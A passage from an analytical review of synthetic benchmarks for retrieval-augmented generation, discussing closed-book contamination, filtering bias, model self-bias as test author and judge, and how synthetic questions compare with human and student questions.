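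Contamination through the source documents is plausible because Chinese Wikipedia and an open dataset made for training language models together supply about 30% of the corpus text. But Qwen could have answered many questions from a general knowledge of finance. High closed-book scores only on questions from those two sources would suggest that Qwen had seen the documents in training, but Wang and colleagues don't report scores by source.

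The judge gives partial credit, so the score of 0.379 isn't the share of questions that Qwen answered correctly from memory. The gain of 0.054 doesn't measure answerability accuracy either, because the retriever often missed the marked passage. The gain would probably be larger if the retriever found that passage every time.

Retrieval matters much more for calculations. With retrieval, Qwen's numerical accuracy rises from 0.126 to 0.329 on the synthetic set and from 0.124 to 0.360 on the human set. A figure from a particular company's report is hard to remember or guess. But Qwen's F1 score, which counts shared words, is lower with retrieval on both sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is essential in specialised fields. Their results support this well for numbers, but less well for Qwen's answers in general.

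Subtracting one score from the other also hides losses. A gain of 5 points could mean that retrieval fixed 5% of the answers, or that it fixed 15% and spoiled 10%. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model scored 83.7% closed-book, about six points more than with retrieved passages. The model correctly named the American footballer Colin Kaepernick's team closed-book, but replied "Not enough information" when retrieval missed the answer. Given only irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. The prompt for the runs with passages told it to answer only from the context, an instruction the closed-book prompt could not include, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Anyone who reports a gain from retrieval should publish both prompts.

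### Closed-book results for newer models

OmniEval's answering models date from 2024, and newer models probably know more. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports closed-book tests of six models, most from 2026, on four benchmarks for AI agents, three of which test web search. The models had four attempts at each question and got credit if any was right. On average, they got credit for 38.9% of the questions. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long web searches, and Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0% on a Chinese counterpart.

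The researchers then had people write 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. All eleven models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored below 2% closed-book. With web search, the top score was 43.2%, compared with 77.3% on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem to be inherently harder, since human searchers solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's.

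Rankings also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 was last of the eleven models on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions, while GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. The researchers attribute this to differences in how much the models already knew. That explanation is reasonable, but the new questions also cover different subjects, such as software flaws and earthquakes, and eleven models are too few to measure a change in ranking precisely.

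How much a benchmark depends on retrieval also varies with the model. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on 700 exam questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Their closed-book scores ranged from 42.3% to 86.7%, but with clean supporting text all five scored between 98.6% and 100%. Retrieval therefore added at least 56 points for the weakest model and at most 14 for the strongest. The choice of answering model can matter more than retrieval. On three sets of medical exam questions in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B scored 85.6% with no documents, over two points more than any of the 7-billion-parameter models with its best retrieval set-up.

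### Remedies and their costs

**Invented names** close the first two routes, at least until someone publishes the new items. They can damage the questions, as the HotpotQA results suggest, and they don't hide general rules. A model asked to compound interest at the fictional Northgate Bank still knows how to compound interest. In a finance test, inventing the regulations as well would make less of the model's knowledge useful, but would also make the test less like real work.

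Recent documents are real, but a model can't have read them if they were written after its training ended. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether systems admit ignorance, using the Minecraft wiki. The systems could search only pages from before 31 March 2025, but 300 of the questions were about pages created later. The researchers compared the dates with each model's training cut-off and also ran a closed-book test. Models could still guess some of the new facts. For example, a model might correctly assume that new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept.

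Questions about recent facts also go out of date, because later models will have trained on those facts. Human-written questions are expensive to replace. *LiveBrowseComp* kept a question only if none of three people could solve it within 30 minutes. In finance, a test limited to the last 90 days would miss most of the older contracts and rules that customers ask about.

**Private documents** can be of any age. *ToolSense* (2026), a test of how well models learn the details of software tools, repeated an experiment on a company's internal catalogue of 8,283 tools, which had never been public. A bank's own documents are also the most relevant to it. However, outsiders can't inspect the items or repeat the test, and a bank that sends its questions to an outside model provider has to trust the provider not to train on them.

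Regeneration replaces test items that have become public with new ones. It can be cheap, as it was for IRB. But a model may still answer new questions from memory if it was trained on the source documents, so the corpus needs renewing too. Every new edition also needs a human check, and scores from different editions are comparable only if the systems are run on both.

### Filters that select by ignorance

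The easiest remedy is to remove every question that a model answers correctly closed-book, as SeedRG does in its last step. The remaining questions are those this model did not answer correctly from memory or by guessing, and another model may answer many of them from memory.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows that test items filtered against one model can still be guessable for stronger ones. The study used 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukrainian exams for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four options, in eight random orders, and items it got right at least five times were removed. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% without seeing the questions. Most of the other models scored close to chance after a correction for their bias toward certain answer positions, so the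 filter failed mainly against the strongest models. A closed-book filter has the same weakness, although it hides documents rather than questions.

Filtering can also make a comparison unfair. Suppose models A and B each know 400 of 1,000 answers, 250 of them in common, and each gets the right passage for 60% of the questions. If memory and retrieval are independent, both score 76%. A designer then removes the 400 questions whose answers A knows. Of the 600 remaining answers, A knows none and B knows 150, or 25%. A now scores 60%, and B scores 60% + 40% × 25% = 70%.

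*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) measured this kind of penalty for filters that remove questions when more than half of a panel of models answer correctly. Being on a panel of eight lowered a model's MMLU score by 6.48 points on average, compared with 1.03 points for a panel of 64. In a similar experiment on programming tasks, filling half of an eight-model panel with one family of models lowered the scores of that family's other members by about 0.66 points. A large and varied panel therefore reduces the bias, but it also removes questions that only some of the models can answer.

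Filtering also changes the mix of questions. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question has an 87.5% chance of being right at least once in three independent attempts, so SeedRG's rule would at first reject most such questions even if the model knew nothing. The closed-book score of a model used for filtering also no longer fairly measures leakage. Moharir and colleagues removed the 190 questions their three models had guessed, and they call those models' remaining closed-book scores "a downward-biased floor by construction".

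A designer can avoid these problems by keeping all the questions and publishing each model's closed-book answers next to its answers with retrieval. To compare two systems, an analyst can report results on the full set and on the questions that neither answering model got right closed-book. The smaller set is filtered the same way for both models, though it will usually be harder and its scores will have wider margins of error.

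## Experiments on whether a model's own test favours it

Writing a test can give a model an advantage on it. The model may misread a fee table the same way when it writes the answer key and when it answers the question, or it may write questions on subjects it handles well. Self-bias is the extra score a model gets on its own test compared with an independent one. It can rank the wrong system first if the model that wrote the test, or a closely related model, is also being tested.

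### Seven models take one another's tests

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then gave every test to all seven. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also took two established human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro.

Raw scores on different tests aren't comparable, because one test may be harder than another. The researchers therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test, and define:

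self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human test

Suppose a model scores 60% on the human test and the reference models also average 60%, so its relative score is 1.00. On its own test, the model scores 55% and the reference models average 50%, so its relative score is 1.10. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10, even though its raw score is lower on its own test.

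The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that would otherwise match the group average therefore scores about 10% above it on its own mathematics test.

Some models did relatively worse on nearly all the machine-written tests than on the human ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, which would inflate those models' scores on the human benchmarks. A statistical check found signs of contamination in two models for mathematics and four for language understanding. This makes the figures for individual models unreliable. It doesn't affect the averages, because the seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on the human test average exactly 1 whichever of them are contaminated.

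Differences in difficulty between tests are a more serious problem for the averages. Suppose a strong and a weak model score 90% and 80% on an easy test, and 60% and 30% on a hard one. If the strong model wrote the hard test and the weak model wrote the easy one, their relative scores on their own tests would be 1.33 and 0.94. The average self-bias would be 0.14, although neither model gained anything from writing its own test. Experiments that keep the questions the same and change one other thing give more persuasive evidence.

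### Wrong keys, familiar subjects and familiar wording

The researchers tested three possible causes. For each, they measured how much a model's relative score rose above its score on the ordinary human benchmark.

| Possible cause | What the model took instead of the human benchmark | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The human questions, with the model's own answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
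| Question domain | The model's own questions, which another model had reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | The human questions and key, after the model had reworded the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Human annotators would have been better for the domain comparison but were too expensive, so it used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. Any mistakes o3-mini made affect that row, and two of the seven models also come from OpenAI. The other two comparisons use answer keys that people had already written.

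Wrong labels account for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The three effects add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so these percentages aren't shares of that total. The causes may overlap or the measurements may be noisy, but either way wrong labels have several times the effect of each of the other two causes.

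There is a mathematical reason to expect models to do better on their own tests. Suppose model A answers a question with X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time, and model B answers X 30% of the time and Y 70%. If each model writes an answer key and then answers the question again, A matches its own key 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and B matches its own 58% of the time. Each matches the other's key only 34% of the time. Yuan and colleagues prove that, on average across a group of models, a model agrees with its own key at least as often as with the key of a randomly chosen member of the group.

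The proof applies whether the answer keys are right or wrong. A model deserves credit for matching a correct key, so the harm comes from the wrong keys, which are about 12% of the machine-written ones by o3-mini's estimate. The model that wrote the test probably has an unusually high *r*, the chance of repeating a wrong answer, in the earlier formula for scores under wrong keys.

### Tests with several authors

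The proposed remedy, also called Silencer, gets several models to work on the same test:

1. Each model proposes topics and other attributes for the questions, and every author draws on the pooled list.
2. A randomly chosen model rewords each question, which the researchers call cross-paraphrase.
3. All the models answer each question, and its author reconsiders the key in light of their answers. This is label calibration.
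4. A program combines the authors' tests. It gives more weight to an author whose test scores the models much as the combined test does.

These results are for mathematics. The starting figure differs from the 0.103 above because the researchers drew the reference models from a larger pool of sixteen.

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with scores on the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
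| Single author | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| With several authors in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| With weighted authors | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Across three subjects and two ways of writing questions, the full method raised the average correlation with human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the fall in self-bias comes from combining questions written by different models. Part of that effect is expected because each of the seven models writes only about a seventh of the test. The higher correlation is better evidence than the fall in self-bias that the mixed test is more accurate, although some of the human benchmarks are probably contaminated.

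Used alone, label calibration lowered self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111, less than the importance of wrong labels might suggest. As judged by o3-mini, the share of correct answer keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2% after the fixes to individual questions. Other models' answers don't help much when those models make the same mistake, and the model that wrote the question still decides the final key.

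Self-bias in mathematics fell to 0.030 with three weighted authors, 0.016 with four and 0.005 with seven. With three authors, weighting made almost no difference because the program had too little information to identify which test was biased. The whole method uses about 30% more tokens than ordinary generation.

Weighting also favours authors that agree with the majority. Three of the seven authors were Qwen models or built on one, so a mistake they shared could look like a consensus. A designer who can use only three or four authors should probably choose them from different companies and weight them equally.

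### When the author also marks the test

A program can grade Silencer's tests by comparing each answer with the key, but translations and long answers often need a judge model, which can introduce its own bias. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich studied models as both test writers and judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text scored the translations from 1 to 6.

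The researchers converted the scores into ranks, where 1 is best. Each column below shows the average ranks on one model's test.

| Translator | Gemini writes and judges | GPT writes and judges | Claude writes and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model ranked first on its own test. The researchers define self-bias here as the gap between a model's rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two. Claude's rank was 1.12 on its own test and averaged 1.67 on the other two, a gap of 0.55 places.

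To separate the two roles, they used an independent program, MetricX-QE, to score the translations of the models' texts. They also had the models judge translations of human-written texts. The table shows how many places each model gained on its own test.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Judged the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
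| Did both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing a test and the bias from judging it compound. All three models showed significantly more bias when they did both than when they only wrote the test. But Gemini and GPT gained more from judging alone than from doing both, so only Claude's results suggest that writing the test adds to a judge's bias. The researchers caution that the judging-only figures aren't directly comparable, because the texts were different.

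They trace much of the writing bias to repetitive text. The models are weak in Bemba and Aymara, so each reuses a few patterns of its own. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. In one, Gemini repeated a single Aymara word dozens of times, then left out the repetition when it translated the text. For all three models, the writing bias was smaller with the 50 least repetitive of each model's 200 texts than with the 50 most repetitive.

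This cause should matter less in languages that the models know well. When the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was at most 0.15 of a place in either direction. The researchers also tried chatbot prompts and describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero. It was for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 gained about 0.21 of a place in both languages, close to its 0.22 in Bemba. None of GPT-4.1's three gains is marked as statistically significant, so the evidence on self-bias in chatbot tests in major languages is unclear.

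The size of the bias is also uncertain because each model's ranking of itself is compared with the ranks the other two give it, and those may be biased too. Suppose all three models are equally good, and Gemini and Claude judge fairly, giving every model a rank of 2. GPT ranks itself 1 and the others 2.5. Gemini's average rank from the other two is then 2.25, so it appears to favour itself by a quarter of a place, even though only GPT is biased. This effect can exaggerate the individual figures, but it can't explain the whole pattern because it requires at least one model to be biased.

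Self-bias is much less of a problem when the models being tested did not write the tests. Three weaker open models, Gemma3, Mistral and Qwen3, ranked in the same order on the Bemba tests, whichever of the three models wrote them.

### GPT-4 as author and judge of search queries

Retrieval tests are closer to RAG. TREC, a series of retrieval competitions run by the US standards agency NIST, included machine-written queries in its 2023 Deep Learning track. The set had 82 queries: 51 from people, 18 from GPT-4 and 13 from T5, an older language model. Human assessors and GPT-4 both judged the passages the competing systems retrieved.

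Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, analysed the scores with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates several influences at once and gives each retrieval system its own baseline. They fitted it to 5,740 scores, which corresponds to 35 systems, 82 queries and two judges.

| Influence | Effect on NDCG | Effect on MAP |
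|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges instead of a person | +0.207 | +0.069 |
| GPT-4 wrote the query | +0.059 | +0.030 |
| Extra effect of a GPT-4 judge on GPT-based systems | +0.018 (p = 0.254) | +0.032 (p = 0.006) |
| Extra effect of a GPT-4 judge on systems that combine GPT and T5 | +0.003 (p = 0.827) | −0.027 (p = 0.014) |

NDCG scores were much higher with GPT-4 as the judge than with human assessors. The 0.069 rise in MAP is less certain, because in the same regression the effect of a GPT-4 judge falls by 0.011 for each extra word in the query. The average query had about seven words, so the rise may disappear for a typical query, unless the researchers measured length as the difference from the average.

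The GPT-4 judge has a small bias towards GPT-based systems, which is statistically significant for MAP but not for NDCG. Systems that combined GPT with T5 lost about as much on MAP as the GPT-only systems gained. If GPT-4 favoured any system containing a GPT model, the combined systems should have gained too.

Two studies that share several authors with this one reached more reassuring conclusions. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) plotted each system's score on machine-written queries against its score on real ones, and found "little to no bias" towards systems that used the language model that wrote the queries. *SynDL* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to judge passages for 1,988 queries from five years of the competition, and reported that GPT-based systems did not rise in the rankings.

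These findings are compatible, mainly because scores and rankings measure different things. A generous judge can raise every system's NDCG by 0.2 without changing their order. A preference of 0.03 on MAP is hard to see in a plot of about thirty systems, but a regression on thousands of scores can detect it. Rankings can also fail to show a bias toward systems that are already at the top. The two best systems in SynDL's comparison have GPT-4 in their names and were already first and second under human judgments, so no bias could have moved them higher.

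The studies also tested GPT-4 in different roles. The 2024 plots for query writing used human judgments, so they tested whether GPT-based systems score higher on queries GPT-4 wrote. The regression tested whether those systems score higher when GPT-4 is the judge. It has no term for GPT-based systems on GPT-4's own queries, so it can't measure authoring bias.

The 2025 study's only evidence on authoring bias is another set of plots. The researchers read them as showing that GPT-4's queries consistently favour GPT-based systems, which contradicts the earlier reading of plots from the same competition. Neither reading is very secure, because both rest on only 18 GPT-4 queries. Expert assessors chose those 18 from 49 candidates, removing queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. This may also have removed some features typical of GPT-4's queries.

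### Questions that come from a document

A RAG item should be less prone to self-bias than a mathematics question. Its answer comes from a passage, so the authoring model has to read correctly but doesn't have to solve a hard problem from its own knowledge. If the Harbour Bond Fund's prospectus gives a fee of 0.5%, nearly any competent model will write the same answer key. The documents also limit which subjects the model can ask about.

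Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *RAGalyst*, tested whether a model's own test favours it. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B each wrote 500 questions from army documents, and each then answered all 1,500 with the same retriever. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against the answer keys on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answering model | GPT-4o-mini's questions | Gemini's questions | Qwen's questions |
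|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.820 | 0.852 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.852 | 0.874 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.876 | 0.859 | 0.888 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.862 | 0.871 |

Gao and colleagues see little evidence of bias, because only Qwen did best on its own questions. That comparison is weak, since Qwen's questions were also the easiest on average. Silencer's measure adjusts for difficulty by dividing each model's score on its own questions by the average score on those questions. The ratios are 0.97 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.01 for Gemini and 1.02 for Qwen. Their average is 1.00, so the average self-bias is zero to two decimal places, compared with 0.103 for Silencer's mathematics tests.

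This is good evidence that documents reduce self-bias, but it covers only one subject and three models. GPT-4o-mini also filtered the questions in all three sets, which may have made the sets more alike. The questions needed little or no reasoning, so wrong answer keys were probably rare.

Other kinds of RAG item give the authoring model more chances to make a mistake. In OmniEval's calculation questions, for example, a model that fails to compound interest when writing the answer key may make the same error when it answers the question. Self-bias is therefore more likely in calculations than in questions whose answer the passage states outright, though no experiment here compares the two.

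Several studies of other tests also report no self-bias, but not all of their methods could have detected it. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) subtracts the average accuracy of other models from the accuracy of the test author's own model family on the same test. The differences are −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini and 2.00 for Claude, which the paper interprets as no family advantage. However, a strong family would get a positive figure even without self-bias, and a weak family could get a negative figure despite self-bias. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) used two versions of a test, one written by GPT-4.1 and one by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini came first on both. GPT-4.1's authorship therefore didn't change the winner, but Gemini's lead on that version might have been larger with an independent author.

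The model that writes a test's questions can also distort scores without favouring itself. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), many models wrote questions based on documents. Some, including phi-4 and GPT-4.1-mini, put so much detail into their questions that they became too easy, and smaller models scored higher than they should have. In a RAG test, a question that repeats much of its source passage would also help a keyword-based retriever.

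For retrieval scores, how passages are marked as relevant may matter more than who wrote the questions. When people judged the passages for the machine-written queries in the 2023 competition, the ranking of systems agreed well with the ranking on real queries (Kendall's tau of 0.82). When only the passage each query was written from counted as relevant, tau fell to 0.16. OmniEval also counts only the source passage as relevant.

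### What this means for OmniEval

GPT-4 wrote OmniEval's questions, but Wang and colleagues tested no GPT model, so self-bias in the strict sense can't have affected the published comparison. It could affect the score of a GPT model that someone added later, especially on the uncorrected synthetic set.

The judge is a more immediate concern because a small Qwen model scored a large Qwen model's answers. The translation study found that judging gave each model a larger advantage than writing the test did. OmniEval's scores don't show an obvious preference, since the judge put Qwen2.5-72B slightly ahead of Llama on the human set and slightly behind on the synthetic set. The researchers could check this properly by having people, or at least a judge from another model family, score the same answers.

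Designers can also limit what the authoring model writes. For the video benchmark *SOMA* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in fixed question templates, and the answers came from existing annotations. This approach would suit the database records in OmniEval's corpus. A program could take the fee and the date from a record, and the model would only phrase the question. The questions would be less varied, but the model couldn't introduce its own misreadings into the answer key.

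A benchmark that uses several models to write its items should record which model wrote each one. Anyone can then make a table like the one for the army documents and check whether models do unusually well on their own questions. If four models had written OmniEval's synthetic test set, an average cell would have only about 25 items from each. That is too few to detect self-bias in one cell, but the roughly 2,000 items per model across the whole grid could be enough to detect a difference of a few points.

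## Comparisons with human-written tests and real users' questions

A more direct way to check a machine-written test is to run the same RAG systems on questions from people and compare the results. A company that only wants to pick the better of two systems can use inflated scores, as long as they rank the systems correctly. But the scores from the two tests need to be close if the company wants to know how many customers will get a good answer.

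### Four retrieval settings and five answering models

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* by van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) compares machine-written questions with human ones on four collections of documents. Two of the collections have public question sets about Wikipedia articles. SQuAD's answers are short extracts from the text, while ASQA's questions are ambiguous and need longer answers. The other two, Launchpad and Sales, have questions that people had asked internal chatbots at the software company Pegasystems. Each collection had between 94 and 100 human questions. GPT-4o wrote another 100 for each, and the researchers deliberately left out the filters that most pipelines use.

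In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers, and the four systems differed only in how much text they gave it. One supplied a single passage, one up to five, one up to ten, and one always ten, however poorly they matched the question. The researchers ranked the systems on the human-written and the synthetic questions and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

| Score used for the ranking | What it measures | Mean tau |
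|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences that the answer shares with the reference answer | 0.84 |
| ROUGE-L | Words shared in the same order | 0.67 |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning to the reference answer | 0.67 |
| Context precision | Whether useful passages come near the top of the list, as judged by a model | 0.08 |

Four systems make six pairs, so the four collections have 24 pairs. A mean tau of 0.84 corresponds to about two pairs ranked in opposite orders. For context precision, about 11 pairs were in opposite orders, close to the 12 expected from random rankings.

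Van Elburg and colleagues say context precision failed because the synthetic questions were easy. The best-matching passage was usually enough to answer one, so every setting scored well. For most of the human sets, one passage was often not enough, and the single-passage system scored below the others. All the systems also generally scored lower on human questions.

The second experiment kept retrieval fixed and varied the answering model among GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model, which was missing from the Sales test. This time the rankings often disagreed, and tau was negative for some combinations of score and collection.

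The researchers suggest that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, which left less room for good answers to differ. This would affect models with different writing styles more than systems that all use the same model. Self-bias may also have contributed, because GPT-4o both wrote the questions and was tested on them. The style of the reference answers can't fully explain why the rankings disagreed, because they also disagreed on two scores that don't use reference answers.

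Neither result is very secure. With four or five systems, one or two close pairs can change tau a lot, so the researchers ran no significance tests. The agreement on retrieval settings was also fairly easy to achieve, because systems with more text generally did better and a test only had to show that one passage is too few. All four systems used the same embedding model, so the experiment doesn't show whether synthetic questions can be used to choose between different retrievers.

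For Launchpad and Sales, experts produced the human benchmark's reference answers by editing chatbot answers, which may favour models that write in a similar way. The synthetic questions were unfiltered, so questions from a more careful pipeline might have agreed better with the human sets.

### Thirty-one search systems

The TREC search competition offers a comparison with many more systems, though only for retrieval. Rahmani and colleagues (2024) ranked 31 systems on 51 real queries and again on 31 machine-written ones. When GPT-4 also judged the passages for the machine-written queries, tau between the two rankings was 0.86, so about 33 of the 465 pairs of systems were in opposite orders. The organisers' report, *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025), also concludes that the two kinds of query can lead to similar outcomes.

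This is better evidence than a tau based on four systems, but expert assessors had picked the 31 machine-written queries from 97 candidates. The entries also ranged from traditional keyword search to systems built on GPT-4, so many pairs were probably easier to rank than two modern retrievers a company might be choosing between.

### The rankings on OmniEval's two sets

OmniEval's synthetic and human sets also rank the systems nearly the same. The table shows Wang and colleagues' MAP scores for the retrievers, with Qwen2.5-72B writing the answers, and their accuracy scores for the answering models, with the best retriever.

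| System | Synthetic set | Human set |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrievers (MAP)** | | |
| GTE-Qwen2-1.5B | 0.4370 | 0.4443 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.3961 | 0.4152 |
| BGE-large-zh | 0.3777 | 0.4153 |
| Jina-zh | 0.3395 | 0.3458 |
| **Answering models (accuracy)** | | |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.4398 | 0.4433 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4326 | 0.4476 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.4099 | 0.4234 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.3402 | 0.3366 |

Each list has one swapped pair, so tau is 0.67 for both. The two swapped retrievers differ by only 0.0001 on the human set. Tau counts this swap the same as one between systems with very different scores, which is a good reason to publish the scores alongside it.

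Llama leads Qwen by 0.7 points on the synthetic set, while Qwen leads by 0.4 points on the human set. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, both leads are within the margins of error, which are up to about 1.1 and 2.3 points respectively. The two sets therefore don't contradict each other, and neither is precise enough to determine which model is more accurate.

Which model wins depends more on the score than on the test set. On the human set, Llama leads on both word-overlap scores, while Qwen leads on all five of the judge's scores. The four models rank in the same order on both sets for four of these seven scores. For each of the other three, one pair of neighbouring models swaps places.

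This agreement is evidence that the annotators' selection and corrections didn't change the overall rankings much. But GPT-4 wrote the questions in both sets, so the agreement isn't evidence that systems would rank the same way on people's own questions.

### Whether similar trends are enough to choose a system

Brehme and Jatowt compared generated questions with manually created ones. They used TRIAD, their multi-hop question generator, to produce questions from the documents behind HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two established multi-hop datasets. They then ran seven RAG setups, a baseline and six variants that each changed one part of it, on both the generated questions and the originals.

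On the MuSiQue documents, as with HotpotQA, the baseline found more of the marked passages for the generated questions (93%) than for the originals (54%). Brehme and Jatowt still argue for using the generated questions because these show similar trends. The table gives answer correctness on the MuSiQue documents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setup | TRIAD's questions | Original questions |
|---|---|---|
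| Baseline: BGE embeddings, five passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.449 | 0.269 |
| GPT-5-nano writes the answers | 0.459 | 0.374 |
| Gemma 4 31B writes the answers | 0.406 | 0.259 |
| Google Embedding-001 | 0.459 | 0.299 |
| Google Embedding-002 | 0.440 | 0.323 |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.242 | 0.200 |
| Three passages instead of five | 0.439 | 0.256 |

The trends are similar. Three of the 21 pairs of setups are in opposite orders and one is tied on the generated questions, for a tau of 0.67. On the HotpotQA documents, only one pair is in opposite orders, for a tau of 0.90. The five setups that differ in retrieval also have the same order by recall (the share of marked passages found) on both collections.

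This is enough for some choices. A company using either test would avoid the MiniLM embeddings. But a company deciding whether GPT-5-nano is worth a higher price than the baseline's model would probably decide differently depending on the test, even though both tests put the two models in the same order. GPT-5-nano improves correctness by 1 point on the generated questions, which is well within the margin of error for 478 questions, and by 10.5 points on the original questions.

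Embedding-002 is a worse case, because it scores 0.9 points below the baseline on the generated questions but 5.4 points above it on the originals. Differences in faithfulness, which measures whether an answer sticks to the retrieved text, also disappear on the generated questions. Gemini leads Gemma by 0.771 to 0.571 on the original MuSiQue questions, but both score 0.886 on the generated ones. When questions are too easy, good and mediocre systems get similar scores, so it takes many more questions to tell them apart.

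HotpotQA and MuSiQue are a limited standard, though, because their questions also came from dataset builders and not from people who needed an answer.

### Questions from Warsaw students

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared synthetic questions with students' real ones. Their chatbot, MiNIonek, answers questions about timetables, scholarships and administrative procedures at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDF files. They also asked students which study-related questions they had recently needed answered, and kept 322 questions from 89 respondents.

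| | Synthetic questions | Student questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share that depend on the three most-used sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share with no static source | 0% | 49% |

One synthetic question is "What administative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote questions such as "Session end date?" or just "Timetable?" Class schedules account for 27% of the students' questions and 8% of the synthetic ones. Questions about internships and thesis procedures are several times more common in the synthetic set.

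The difference in the number of sources covered is partly due to the size of the sets, because only 165 of the student questions had a source. Even if the synthetic questions were spread evenly across sources, a random 165 of them would cover only about 105, which is still twice as many as the students' questions covered.

No page in the collection answered the other 157 student questions. Some needed live data or the student's personal details, and others were too vague to match to one document. The synthetic set had no such questions because every question in it was based on a document. It therefore couldn't test whether the chatbot declines, asks for clarification or refers the student to a person.

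### What happened to the best retriever

Kucia and Gawlik tested three configurations with the same embedding model and compared them mainly on how often a correct source was in the top five results (Hit@5). Two configurations searched only by similarity of meaning, and the third, a hybrid, also matched keywords.

| Configuration | Hit@5, synthetic | Hit@5, students | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
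| ChromaDB, similarity only | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, similarity only | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

A developer with only the synthetic set would choose the hybrid. But the hybrid has no lead on the students' questions, and it takes 1.7 times as long as similarity search with the same software and eight times as long as the fastest option. Kucia and Gawlik think keyword matching helps with long questions that share many words with a document but adds nothing when the query is only a few words.

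They also say that the ranking inverts, which is too strong because the difference between 0.527 and 0.545 on 165 questions is three questions. The data support the weaker claim that the hybrid's advantage did not appear on student questions, but 165 questions are too few to rule out an advantage of a few points.

The hybrid's scores on the student questions also need checking. They match ChromaDB's to three decimal places on all five published measures, although the two differ on every measure with synthetic questions. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, and the paper doesn't mention it.

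The overall drop in scores is much better supported, because the difference in size between the two sets can't explain it. The synthetic set is over ten times larger, so the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 165 questions from it. The hybrid's Hit@5 averaged 0.896 on these samples and never fell below 0.824, far above the 0.527 on student questions. The samples also had nearly the same mix of categories as the full synthetic set.

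The mix of topics can't explain much of the difference in scores either. Hit@5 was lower on the student questions than on the synthetic ones in six of the seven largest categories that both sets share. Weighting the synthetic categories by student demand, as a company might weight grid cells by traffic, would probably not have predicted the scores on the student questions.

### Five pages for every question

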